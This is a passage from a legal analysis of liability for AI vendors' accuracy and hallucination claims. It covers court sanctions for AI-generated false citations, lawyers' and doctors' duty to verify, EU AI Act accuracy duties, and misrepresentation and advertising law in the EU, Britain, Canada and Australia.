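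The definition in clause 2 matters most. A warranty against "fabricated citations" would guarantee only that the references exist, which Lotan and colleagues found to be true of OpenEvidence's references. A product could meet that warranty and still often give wrong answers.

The breach number is 28 and not 21 because of chance. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 21 or more wrong answers about 44% of the time, so a vendor that kept its promise would often fail. It would contain 28 or more only about 4% of the time. The price of that protection is that a worse product sometimes passes, and the second test in clause 4 reduces this risk:

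| True error rate | Chance of breach in the first test | Chance of breach after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 15% | 68% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year in advance, and the first test finds 24 wrong answers, or 12%. That is above the promised rate but is not yet a breach. The firm asks for a second test, which finds 31 wrong answers, or 15.5%, so ExampleLaw is in breach. ExampleLaw refunds $30,000, half of the fees for the six months. The firm also claims $30,000 for the 150 hours it spends rechecking old work, at $200 an hour. It then ends the contract with four months left and recovers $40,000 in prepaid fees, for a total of $100,000. ExampleLaw also pays for both tests.

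Vendors will resist some of this, particularly clause 7. They can fairly say that one firm's questions may be unusually hard, and could ask for a higher threshold or a trial period before the warranty begins. Claiming that measurement is impossible would be less convincing, because Thomson Reuters' AI terms already let it use customers' prompts and outputs to check that its AI remains "safe, ethical and effective". If a vendor advertises a 5% error rate but will not accept even a 10% limit in the contract, the buyer should not rely on the advertised figure.

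## When a professional relied on the tool and it was wrong

A lawyer or doctor who passes on an AI tool's mistake is normally responsible for it, whatever the vendor advertised. US courts have fined lawyers, denied them fees and removed them from cases over errors in filings prepared with AI tools, including products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. No court appears to have ordered a vendor to share the cost. A vendor's false advertising is therefore a weak defence for a bad filing, but the firm may still have a good legal claim against the vendor for the savings the product failed to deliver.

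### The duty to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of any AI tool they use and to check its output. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may do less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the ABA's example, a lawyer using a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has compared some of the tool's summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

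Checking a small sample of the tool's output could be a weak test. A lawyer who finds no mistakes in 20 contract summaries can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. At a 14% error rate, the tool would misreport about 70 of the next 500 contracts.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from June 1. It allows lawyers and parties to use AI in court papers and states that they should not have to disclose it. If a court adopts the model rule in an appendix, anyone who signs a paper prepared with AI certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious" cases, statutes or other material.

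In its June announcement, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) described that review as a requirement of the new rule but did not mention that each court decides whether to adopt it. Lawyers in other New York courts still face sanctions under older rules for false statements of fact and frivolous arguments. Those rules also matter for misgrounded citations, because a real case cited for something it does not hold is not obviously "fabricated or fictitious".

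Doctors have a similar responsibility. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note adopts it as their own record, and in a malpractice case the court asks whether the doctor took reasonable care. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Errors in medical notes are harder for outsiders to find than false citations in public filings, which an opposing lawyer can look up. A wrong drug in a patient's record may go unnoticed until it causes harm. This is probably why the published cases are mostly about lawyers.

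### Errors from specialised tools in court

The clearest account comes from the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the criminal appeal in which a court-appointed lawyer lost the fee after using CoCounsel. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel drafted the opening brief, and the lawyer then worked on it for six hours. They prepared the reply brief the same way. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

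Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited, and the briefs misstated two decisions. The opening brief described *United States v. Washington* as reversing a sentencing enhancement that the court had upheld. It also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone else, although that defendant had conceded doing so. These errors would not have breached a vendor's promise that its tool provides only real citations.

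The lawyer told the court that the program was unfamiliar, and did not blame Thomson Reuters' advertising. The judges held that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They cited the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, although LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covered older products, not this one.

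The lawyer, who had never been disciplined in a 40-year career, lost the fee and may face disciplinary proceedings. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The law firm Kegler Brown contrasts the decision with *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals ruling from four days earlier, and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish lawyers who fail to do so.

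In another case, the lawyer did cite the vendor's advertising. In *Flowz Digital LLC v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered the lawyer to explain a brief. The judge could not find one of the cited cases after several searches and doubted that two others were relevant. The lawyer had cited one of those two on the difference between direct and derivative claims, but the case did not address that difference.

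*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, includes a case in which a lawyer had used Lexis+ AI and told the court that LexisNexis marketed it as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". The court still fined the lawyer and made a bar referral. LLRX reports a $3,500 fine in what is almost certainly the same case. The lawyer had also broken the judge's standing order to disclose the use of AI, so part of the fine may have been for that. LexisNexis could add that it promised accuracy only for linked citations, and the sanctions order does not show whether the citation to the missing case was linked.

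The lawyer who pointed to Eve's presentations to explain false citations was at first hesitant about AI because of "horror stories" about invented cases, according to the statement that LLRX quotes. The lawyer remembered a promise to "minimize hallucinations", but Eve went further on its website. It said minimising the risk was "not enough" and advertised an extra layer, "Trust but Verify", that would make answers easier to trust and check. LLRX does not name the case or report a penalty.

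In other cases it is harder to tell what the specialised tool contributed, because the lawyer used several tools or gave the court a poor explanation. In February 2026, the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors in one brief. The lawyer blamed "publicly available" versions of the cases and, when the court asked which ones, named several databases, including Casetext and vLex. The court found this misleading because both are generative AI products, and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

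The table shows five more. Two are from Charlotin's database, one is from National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025), and one is from Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*.

| Case | Tools the lawyer named | What was wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini | About 9 of 27 citations, including at least two to cases that do not exist | Two law firms opposing State Farm paid $31,100 towards its costs |
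| *United States v. Burke* (2025) | Westlaw's AI tools and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 13 false quotations from cases, among other errors | The lawyer had to file the motion again |
| *Mahala v. Clalit* (Israel, 2025) | Takdin AI, a legal database with AI features | At least 8 fictitious or irrelevant citations | The client paid 40,000 shekels and the lawyer 10,000; the court struck out the proposed class action |
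| A case before Judge Amit Mehta (2025) | Grammarly, ProWritingAid and Lexis's citation checker | All nine citations | The lawyer paid sanctions, including the other side's fees and costs |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026) | LexisNexis's AI features, though the lawyer never showed that they caused the errors | Numerous nonexistent cases | The lawyer paid $2,500 |

These cases show that lawyers using specialised tools still file false citations, but they don't show how often the tools fail. Courts catch only some errors, and nobody has counted the filings that lawyers prepared with the same tools without trouble. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that specialised tools seem more reliable than general ones but still make errors.

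### Can a professional rely on the vendor's claim?

A vendor sued by one of these lawyers would argue that nobody with professional training could have relied on its accuracy claim. The vendor tells users to verify the product's answers, and lawyers' ethics rules require them to do so. LexisNexis wrote in August 2025 that "the ultimate responsibility for verification and validation remains with the legal professional". The courts' view of lawyers also helps the vendor. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

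Customers can reply that vendors sell these products to save checking. On May 15, 2025, LexisNexis (2025) told lawyers that its linked citations gave them "confidence they need to rely on what they cite". A week later, LexisNexis (2025) listed court sanctions among the consequences of misused AI and wrote that Lexis+ AI "is engineered to prevent those risks". The *Flowz* sanction came eight days after that, but the lawyer had filed the brief before either post appeared and could not have relied on them. The posts still show what the company wanted buyers to expect.

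A firm has a good argument that it relied on the vendor's accuracy claim when it decided to buy the product. But when a lawyer relies on a particular answer in a filing, the vendor has a strong defence, because the lawyer had a duty to verify it. The ethics rules forbid filing an unchecked answer, so a court would probably find the reliance unjustified. It would also be reluctant to let the lawyer pass a fine on to the vendor, since the fine punishes the lawyer's own conduct.

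The defence is much weaker when the firm complains about the purchase. In most states, the victim of a deliberate lie does not have to investigate it. The US Supreme Court illustrated this rule in *Field v. Mans* (1995) with a seller who falsely says that a piece of land has no mortgage. The buyer may rely on that statement even if they could have discovered the truth by walking across the street to the records office. A law firm has a better excuse than the land buyer, because it would have to grade hundreds of answers to discover that an error rate was false. But the firm could not rely on a claim it knew was false or that was obviously false. A lawyer who had read about the Stanford tests might have trouble saying that they believed "100% hallucination-free".

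New York law expects sophisticated buyers in particular to use the means they have to check a seller's statements. But in *DDJ Management v. Rhone Group* (2010), the state's highest court held that a buyer who has insisted on a written representation will often be justified in accepting it without further inquiry. A firm that gets the vendor to state its error rate in writing is therefore in a better position than one that relied on a figure from a website.

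If the vendor was careless rather than dishonest, the customer's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate what it recovers. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 after a bad filing, and a jury finds the firm 70% at fault for not checking and the vendor 30% at fault for carelessly publishing an accuracy figure. If the contract and the economic loss rule allow the claim, the firm would recover $30,000 in New York. It would recover nothing in the many states that bar claimants who are mostly to blame, or in the few that bar claimants who are at all to blame. If the vendor committed fraud, the customer's carelessness is generally no defence.

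Drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, and a vendor of medical AI might argue that the same rule applies to it. This defence works only if the warning was adequate. A vendor that warned doctors to check every note would undermine that warning if its salespeople called the product nearly error-free.

### Rules that assume evidence nobody has published

It is hard for lawyers to decide how much to check if they do not know how often a tool is wrong. *From Process to Evidence*, by James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, examines the state's court rules, ethics guidance and training materials and finds that they repeatedly assume lawyers know this. Trainers tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide for legal aid organisations advises them to measure error rates themselves. But a committee of the state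 bar has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

Williams argues that a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail. Without the other information, courts and law firms have relied on training, checklists and policies. The New York courts, for example, approve AI tools for their own staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for legal research. A vendor that advertised this approval could easily mislead a buyer.

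Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026 in which a lawyer filed AI hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (Mississippi Free Press, 2026) reports that the judge removed the lawyers on both sides and that two of them admitted signing documents without checking the sources. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much checking the tool and task required, but that seems too lenient on lawyers who did no checking at all.

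Williams's more important point is that a lawyer can look up a citation in the draft, but nothing in the draft reveals a controlling case that the tool missed. Williams concludes that "review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". This is slightly too strong, because an experienced lawyer may notice the gap and a separate search will sometimes find the case. But that search is part of the work the tool was supposed to replace. New York's model rule avoids the problem because lawyers certify only that nothing is fabricated, which leaves omissions to the general duty of competence.

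Lawyers can use the error rate from a random sample of a tool's answers to decide how much time to spend checking a memo, although the rate does not show whether that particular memo contains an error. Williams also argues that the statistical methods lawyers use to test document-search software do not work for generated text, because every document is unique, but this underestimates the usefulness of sampling.

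### What the checking costs

Suppose again that a memo takes three hours to write by hand and a tool drafts it in a minute. The draft cites 20 cases, and a lawyer needs six minutes to read each case properly and 20 minutes to replace a bad one. The table compares a tool that gets 10% of its citations wrong with one that gets 1% wrong, assuming the errors are independent and the lawyer catches them all.

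| | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check 20 citations | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Average time to replace bad ones | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time saved if the lawyer checks everything | About 20 minutes | About 56 minutes |
| Time saved if the lawyer checks nothing | About 3 hours | About 3 hours |
| Chance that an unchecked memo contains a bad citation | 88% | 18% |

The need to verify the output can cancel most of the time saved, a problem Williams calls the "verification-value paradox", using a term from earlier research. A tenfold improvement in accuracy saves the careful lawyer only 36 minutes, while skipping the checks would save two hours or more. The lawyer cannot skip them for a court filing, even at a 1% error rate, because the judges in *Farris* expect lawyers to examine "every citation".

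A lawyer has more choice about whether to check an internal memo. If an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $300, checking and repairing the memo costs about $800 with the less accurate tool and $620 with the better one. Dividing those costs by the chance that the memo contains a bad citation gives the average loss from a faulty memo above which checking is worthwhile, which is about $900 with the less accurate tool and $3,400 with the better one. A lawyer who believed a false claim of a 1% error rate might therefore reasonably skip checks that were badly needed.

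Software can do some of the checking, but not reliably. In a 2026 benchmark that Williams describes, the program that caught the most citation errors found 83% of them, and it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. If it did as well on these memos, about 29% of the memos from the less accurate tool would still contain a bad citation. It also wouldn't find cases the memos had missed. A lawyer who repeated the research to look for those cases could spend another three hours and lose far more time than the tool had saved.

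A careful firm can also lose money in this example. If a tool advertised as wrong 1% of the time is actually wrong 10% of the time, the firm spends an extra 36 minutes on every memo. Over 500 memos a year, that is 300 hours, or $90,000. The vendor cannot defend itself by saying the firm should have checked the citations, because the firm spent the extra time checking them.

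## The law in the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia

A law firm that buys software because of a false accuracy claim probably has a better chance of recovering its money under English or Australian law than under New York law. In the European Union and Britain, the consumer authorities' strongest powers do not protect business customers. Canada and Australia mostly apply the same advertising rules whoever the buyer is. No court or regulator in these four places appears to have ruled on an advertised hallucination rate. The closest case ended in April 2026, when three chatbot companies promised the Italian authorities clearer warnings.

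### European advertising law

An EU directive sets out what member countries' national laws must achieve. A 2005 directive covers unfair practices towards consumers, and *Directive 2006/114/EC* protects traders against misleading advertising. A law firm buying software is a trader, so it normally has to rely on the second.

Under that directive, advertising is misleading if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches and affect what they buy. Anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a competitor, must be able to challenge it before a court or public authority, which can order the vendor to stop without proof of loss or fault. The directive does not entitle misled customers to compensation; that depends on national law.

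Countries can protect businesses more strongly than the directive requires. Germany's unfair competition act bans misleading statements to business customers as well as consumers, and competitors regularly use it to get injunctions. Italy extends its consumer rules on unfair practices to businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover, so a three-lawyer practice could qualify.

National law also determines who must prove that a claim is true or false. But under the European Union directive on business advertising, courts and authorities should be able to make traders produce evidence for their factual claims. The consumer directive has a matching rule, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 12*, which lets a court or authority treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. A vendor that refuses to show its test can therefore lose even if nobody has measured its error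 rate.

The European rule is weaker than the US rule that a vendor must have its evidence before it advertises. A vendor in Europe has to produce evidence only if a court or authority asks for it, and the court or authority must first consider the vendor's legitimate interests, which could include keeping test data confidential. The rule also does not require the evidence to predate the claim. A vendor could guess an error rate, run a test only when an authority asked, and keep the claim if the guess turned out to be right.

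### Italy's hallucination cases

The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It was concerned that they had not properly warned users about hallucinations. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority argued that the missing information could affect a person's decision to use a service, even a free one. It was especially worried about people who ask chatbots about health, finance and law.

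The authority closed all three cases on April 30, 2026, without finding that any company had broken the law. The companies agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, and to tell people before they sign up that the output may be unreliable and needs checking. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines.

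These cases were about missing warnings on general chatbots, not false accuracy figures for professional tools. By the same reasoning, though, a company that tells consumers its tool does not hallucinate is in a worse position than one that says too little about hallucinations. The remedy, a general warning, would not help a law firm much because it does not show whether the tool is wrong 1% or 30% of the time.

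### The AI Act's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their makers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must be complete and correct and state the accuracy that the maker has tested and that users can expect. A maker that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

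The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or require a particular metric. The maker of a sepsis alarm could declare a high area under the curve, and a hospital might not realise that most flagged patients do not have sepsis, as with Epic's model. The hospital should also ask what share of flagged patients have sepsis.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of these choices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, and shows the others as still in development.

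A legal research vendor's duty to provide an accuracy figure depends on whom it built the product for. The Act's Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret the law or apply it to facts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tools for the parties and their lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. Articles 13 and 15 therefore do not require a vendor to provide an accuracy figure with an assistant sold to law firms, even if a lawyer uses it to write a court filing.

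The same product could be high-risk if the vendor also offered it to judges. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and that sales materials help show that purpose. Thomson Reuters already promotes CoCounsel Legal for use in courts. If a vendor did that in the EU, it might have to declare an accuracy level, and a law firm buying the same version could ask for the figure. Tools for arbitrators are also covered, because arbitrators' decisions normally bind the parties. A partner who sits as an arbitrator might therefore get an accuracy figure for a research tool when colleagues who argue cases do not.

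The line between search and legal reasoning is harder to draw. Under the draft, a case-law search engine that summarises its results is exempt as a narrow procedural task. But a system that identifies the relevant legal points, summarises the text and draws conclusions from several sources is likely to be high-risk. A typical AI research assistant does both. Its maker would have a strong incentive to call it a search engine, although answering a legal question seems closer to the second description.

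Medical tools mostly come under the Act through Annex I, which lists product safety laws. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under the EU's medical device rules, and AI software that needs one is high-risk. A sepsis alarm should therefore count as high-risk, while an AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device. An AI-text detector sold to universities could fall under Annex III, which includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, though its vendor could argue that an essay written at home is not a test.

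None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the standards were late:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as tools for judges | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

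A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore use an old sepsis alarm for years without a declared accuracy level. Vendors of language-model products often replace their models, so they would find it harder to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

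The new regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product safety law protects people equally well, which could benefit medical device makers. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and no final version appears to have followed.

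### Product liability and purely financial loss

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even without proof that they were careless. The rule applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, according to heise online's *EU directive*. European customers can therefore avoid arguing over whether online software counts as goods, a troublesome question in US warranty law.

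But the new rules will hardly ever help a law firm. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they cover damage only to natural persons (people, not companies). They provide compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, property used only for professional purposes, or professional data. A firm that loses a client after filing a false citation therefore can't get compensation under this directive.

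An injured patient has a much better case. If a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, the patient could sue the scribe's maker without having a contract with it. The maker's disclaimer would not limit that liability. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by how its maker presents it, including in advertising, so a maker that told doctors they could skip checking the notes would have raised the level of safety people could expect.

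The maker could respond that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court held under the old directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive also says that information is not a product, but it treats AI systems as products. Courts will have to decide how this applies to a program whose whole function is to produce information. The patient's argument seems stronger, since the software left out the allergy because of how it processed the conversation, whereas a newspaper only prints what a writer wrote.

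The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date by one day, so the new directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The old directive still applies to earlier products.

### Britain

British law also treats consumers and businesses separately. The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 ban advertising that is likely to deceive traders and affect what they buy. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but a company can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and local trading standards officers can also ask a court for an injunction. In those cases, the court can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. A misled business can complain to these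 bodies but cannot claim damages under the regulations.

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The power covers practices that harm consumers, so the CMA could use it against a chatbot sold to the public but not against a research tool sold only to law firms. It might also cover a detector sold to both universities and individual students, because of the sales to students.

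The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator, can help businesses as well as private consumers. Its code requires advertisers to have documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, and defines "consumers" as anyone likely to see the advertisement, including at work. A law firm can therefore complain for free about a slogan on a vendor's website, and the vendor has to produce its test. The ASA cannot fine the vendor or give the firm its money back, but it can publish its ruling, tell the vendor to remove the claim and, if the vendor refuses, refer it to trading standards.

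The firm's best way to recover money in England is usually a claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. The firm must show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, that the statement helped persuade the firm to sign, and that the firm lost money as a result. The vendor is then liable unless it proves that, up to the time of the contract, it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so. Unlike in a New York claim for negligent misrepresentation, the firm does not have to prove carelessness or a special relationship with the vendor. Scotland has separate rules, which do not shift the burden of proof to the vendor.

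*Howard Marine v. Ogden* (1978) shows how demanding the test can be. The owner of two barges told a contractor that each could carry about 1,600 tonnes, relying on a mistaken entry in Lloyd's Register, a respected reference book. The true figure was 1,055 tonnes, and the owner's manager had seen documents indicating this. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had not proved reasonable grounds for the statement. An AI vendor would have the same difficulty proving reasonable grounds if it advertised a good score from an outside benchmark while its own tests showed many more errors.

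Under the act, a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation is also ineffective unless the vendor shows that it was reasonable. In *First Tower Trustees v. CDS* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied that test to a clause stating that one party had not relied on the other's statements. A court might accept such a clause between a vendor and a large law firm with its own negotiators. The clause would be harder to defend in standard terms that a small practice had to accept, particularly if the practice could not have tested the vendor's claim.

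In the English case *Tyndaris v. MMWWVWM*, an investment company sued a customer for unpaid fees. The customer, which had lost more than $20 million, replied that the company had misrepresented what its AI trading system could do. The court does not appear to have ruled on that accusation. The case suggests that a customer would use misrepresentation law against an AI vendor, but it does not show how well that would work.

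### Canada

Canada's Competition Act has the clearest rule on evidence. A company must not make a claim to the public about a product's performance unless the claim is based on an "adequate and proper test", and the company has to prove it did the test. "Product" includes services, and the rule is not limited to claims made to consumers, so it covers a research tool advertised to law firms on a public website. A remark to one firm in a private meeting might not count as a claim to the public.

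Canadian law requires a company to test a performance claim before making it. The telephone company Rogers advertised that customers of its Chatr brand would have fewer dropped calls than customers of newer networks. In 2013 an Ontario court rejected the Competition Bureau's argument that the claim was false, but held that Rogers had not tested it properly in some cities before advertising there. The court later ordered Rogers to pay C$500,000. An AI vendor that advertised a hallucination rate without testing it would be in much the same position, even if the rate turned out to be correct.

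A test can be "adequate" without proving the claim with certainty. In *Imperial Brush* (2008), which concerned a product said to clean chimneys, the Competition Tribunal looked for a controlled test that minimised subjective judgment and, where possible, used more than one independent sample. It did not excuse small companies. For a legal AI tool, this suggests using a fixed definition of an error and graders who do not know which product they are marking. Having an engineer try 20 questions and judge the answers informally would probably not be adequate.

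For a first order, a court or the tribunal can require a corporation to pay up to C$10 million or three times the benefit it gained (or 3% of its worldwide revenue if the benefit can't reasonably be worked out), whichever is higher. It can order refunds only if the claim was false or misleading, not merely untested. A company that took proper care to prevent the breach can avoid both the penalty and the refunds.

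Any six adults who live in Canada, including six people from the same law firm, can require the Competition Bureau to open an inquiry into a vendor's claim. Since June 2025, a private party has also been able to bring a case to the Competition Tribunal if the tribunal agrees that the case is in the public interest. To get damages under the Competition Act, a firm must prove that the vendor misled the public knowingly or recklessly. Otherwise it must sue for breach of contract or negligence.

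There seems to be no Canadian case about a vendor's claim that its AI is accurate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, but the case concerned the chatbot's answer, not a claim about its accuracy.

### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce". A vendor can breach the section even if it honestly believes its claims. Despite the law's name, businesses can sue under section 18, whether they are misled customers or competitors. They can ask for damages, an injunction or an order cancelling the contract.

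The customer normally has to prove that the claim was misleading and caused its loss. But if the claim was a prediction, such as "you will find 90% fewer errors", Australian law treats it as misleading unless the vendor produces evidence of reasonable grounds for it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can send a vendor a notice giving it 21 days to supply material supporting a claim, but a customer cannot.

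Australian courts do not generally let a contract exclude liability for misleading conduct. In *Henjo v. Collins Marrickville* (1988), the buyer of a Sydney restaurant found that the restaurant was licensed for far fewer seats than it had. The buyer had stated in the contract that it relied on its own inquiries, but it still won. An "as is" clause would therefore protect an AI vendor much less in Sydney than in New York. A clear warning beside the claim could still help the vendor show that the claim misled nobody, and a court can reduce the damages if the customer failed to take reasonable care.

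A business that pays no more than A$100,000 usually has further rights, because it counts as a consumer under the law's guarantees about quality and fitness for purpose. A law firm with an A$60,000 subscription could rely on these guarantees, although the vendor may be able to limit the remedy to supplying the service again.

Section 18 carries no fine, but a related ban on false claims about performance does. The maximum fine for a company is A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot determine that benefit, the maximum is A$50 million or 30% of the company's turnover during the breach, whichever is greater.

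The commission has used these rules against claims about software, though apparently not against a claim about hallucinations. Trivago told travellers that its website would help them find the cheapest hotel rates. After experts examined its ranking algorithm, the Federal Court found that in about two-thirds of listings the top offer was not the cheapest, because the algorithm gave an advantage to hotel sites that paid Trivago more. Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million in 2022. A court could test a claim about a legal research tool in the same way, by having experts grade a sample of its answers and comparing the result with the advertisement.

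### "Hallucination-free citations" in four cities

Suppose Brightlaw, the invented vendor from the example about competitors' suits, sells a tool that it advertises as giving "hallucination-free citations" to law firms in Milan, London, Toronto and Sydney. Each firm has 20 lawyers. Experts check 1,000 citations and find that all of them lead to real cases, but 80 of the cases do not support the sentence that cites them. Brightlaw tested only whether the cases existed. Each firm paid 90,000 in its own currency for a tool worth 50,000, so it overpaid by 40,000. It spent another 30,000 rechecking old work, for a total loss of 70,000.

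| City | Who must prove what | What a regulator or court can order against the claim | What the firm can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | The authority can require Brightlaw to produce evidence | A ban on the claim and a fine | Depends on Italian contract law |
| London | The firm proves the statement was false; Brightlaw proves it had reasonable grounds | An injunction or criminal fine; the ASA can tell Brightlaw to remove the claim | Up to £70,000 |
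| Toronto | Brightlaw proves it did an adequate test first | An order to stop and a penalty of C$10 million or more | Nothing under the testing rule; up to C$70,000 if it proves negligence or recklessness |
| Sydney | The firm proves the claim was misleading | An injunction and a penalty of A$50 million or more | Up to A$70,000, less any reduction for the firm's own carelessness |

As in the competitor's suit, much depends on whether "hallucination-free" promises only that the cases are real or also that they support the answer. If a court chose the narrower reading, Brightlaw's test would match the claim, and Brightlaw would probably win in all four cities. An Australian judge could decide what the phrase means without the customer survey that a competitor would probably need in the United States. In London, Brightlaw could show that it honestly meant the narrower promise, which would help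 it against an accusation of fraud. But if the court decided that the phrase conveyed the broader promise, Brightlaw would still have no reasonable grounds for making it.

Sydney is the best place for the firm to sue, because Brightlaw could not rely on its good faith and probably could not rely on its disclaimer. London is nearly as good, and is better for a firm that can show the statement was false but knows nothing about how Brightlaw tested it. Toronto is the best place to stop the accuracy claim, because the Competition Bureau would not have to prove that any citation was wrong. In Milan, the firm may still recover its loss, but EU advertising law gives it little help.

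A clause choosing the governing law can change these results. If the London firm had agreed to New York law, an English court would probably apply it to the misrepresentation claim as well, and the firm could not rely on the 1967 act. Australian law is harder to avoid. The Federal Court applied Australia's consumer guarantees and its ban on misleading conduct to the American games company Valve, even though Valve argued that the law of Washington State governed its contracts with Australian customers.
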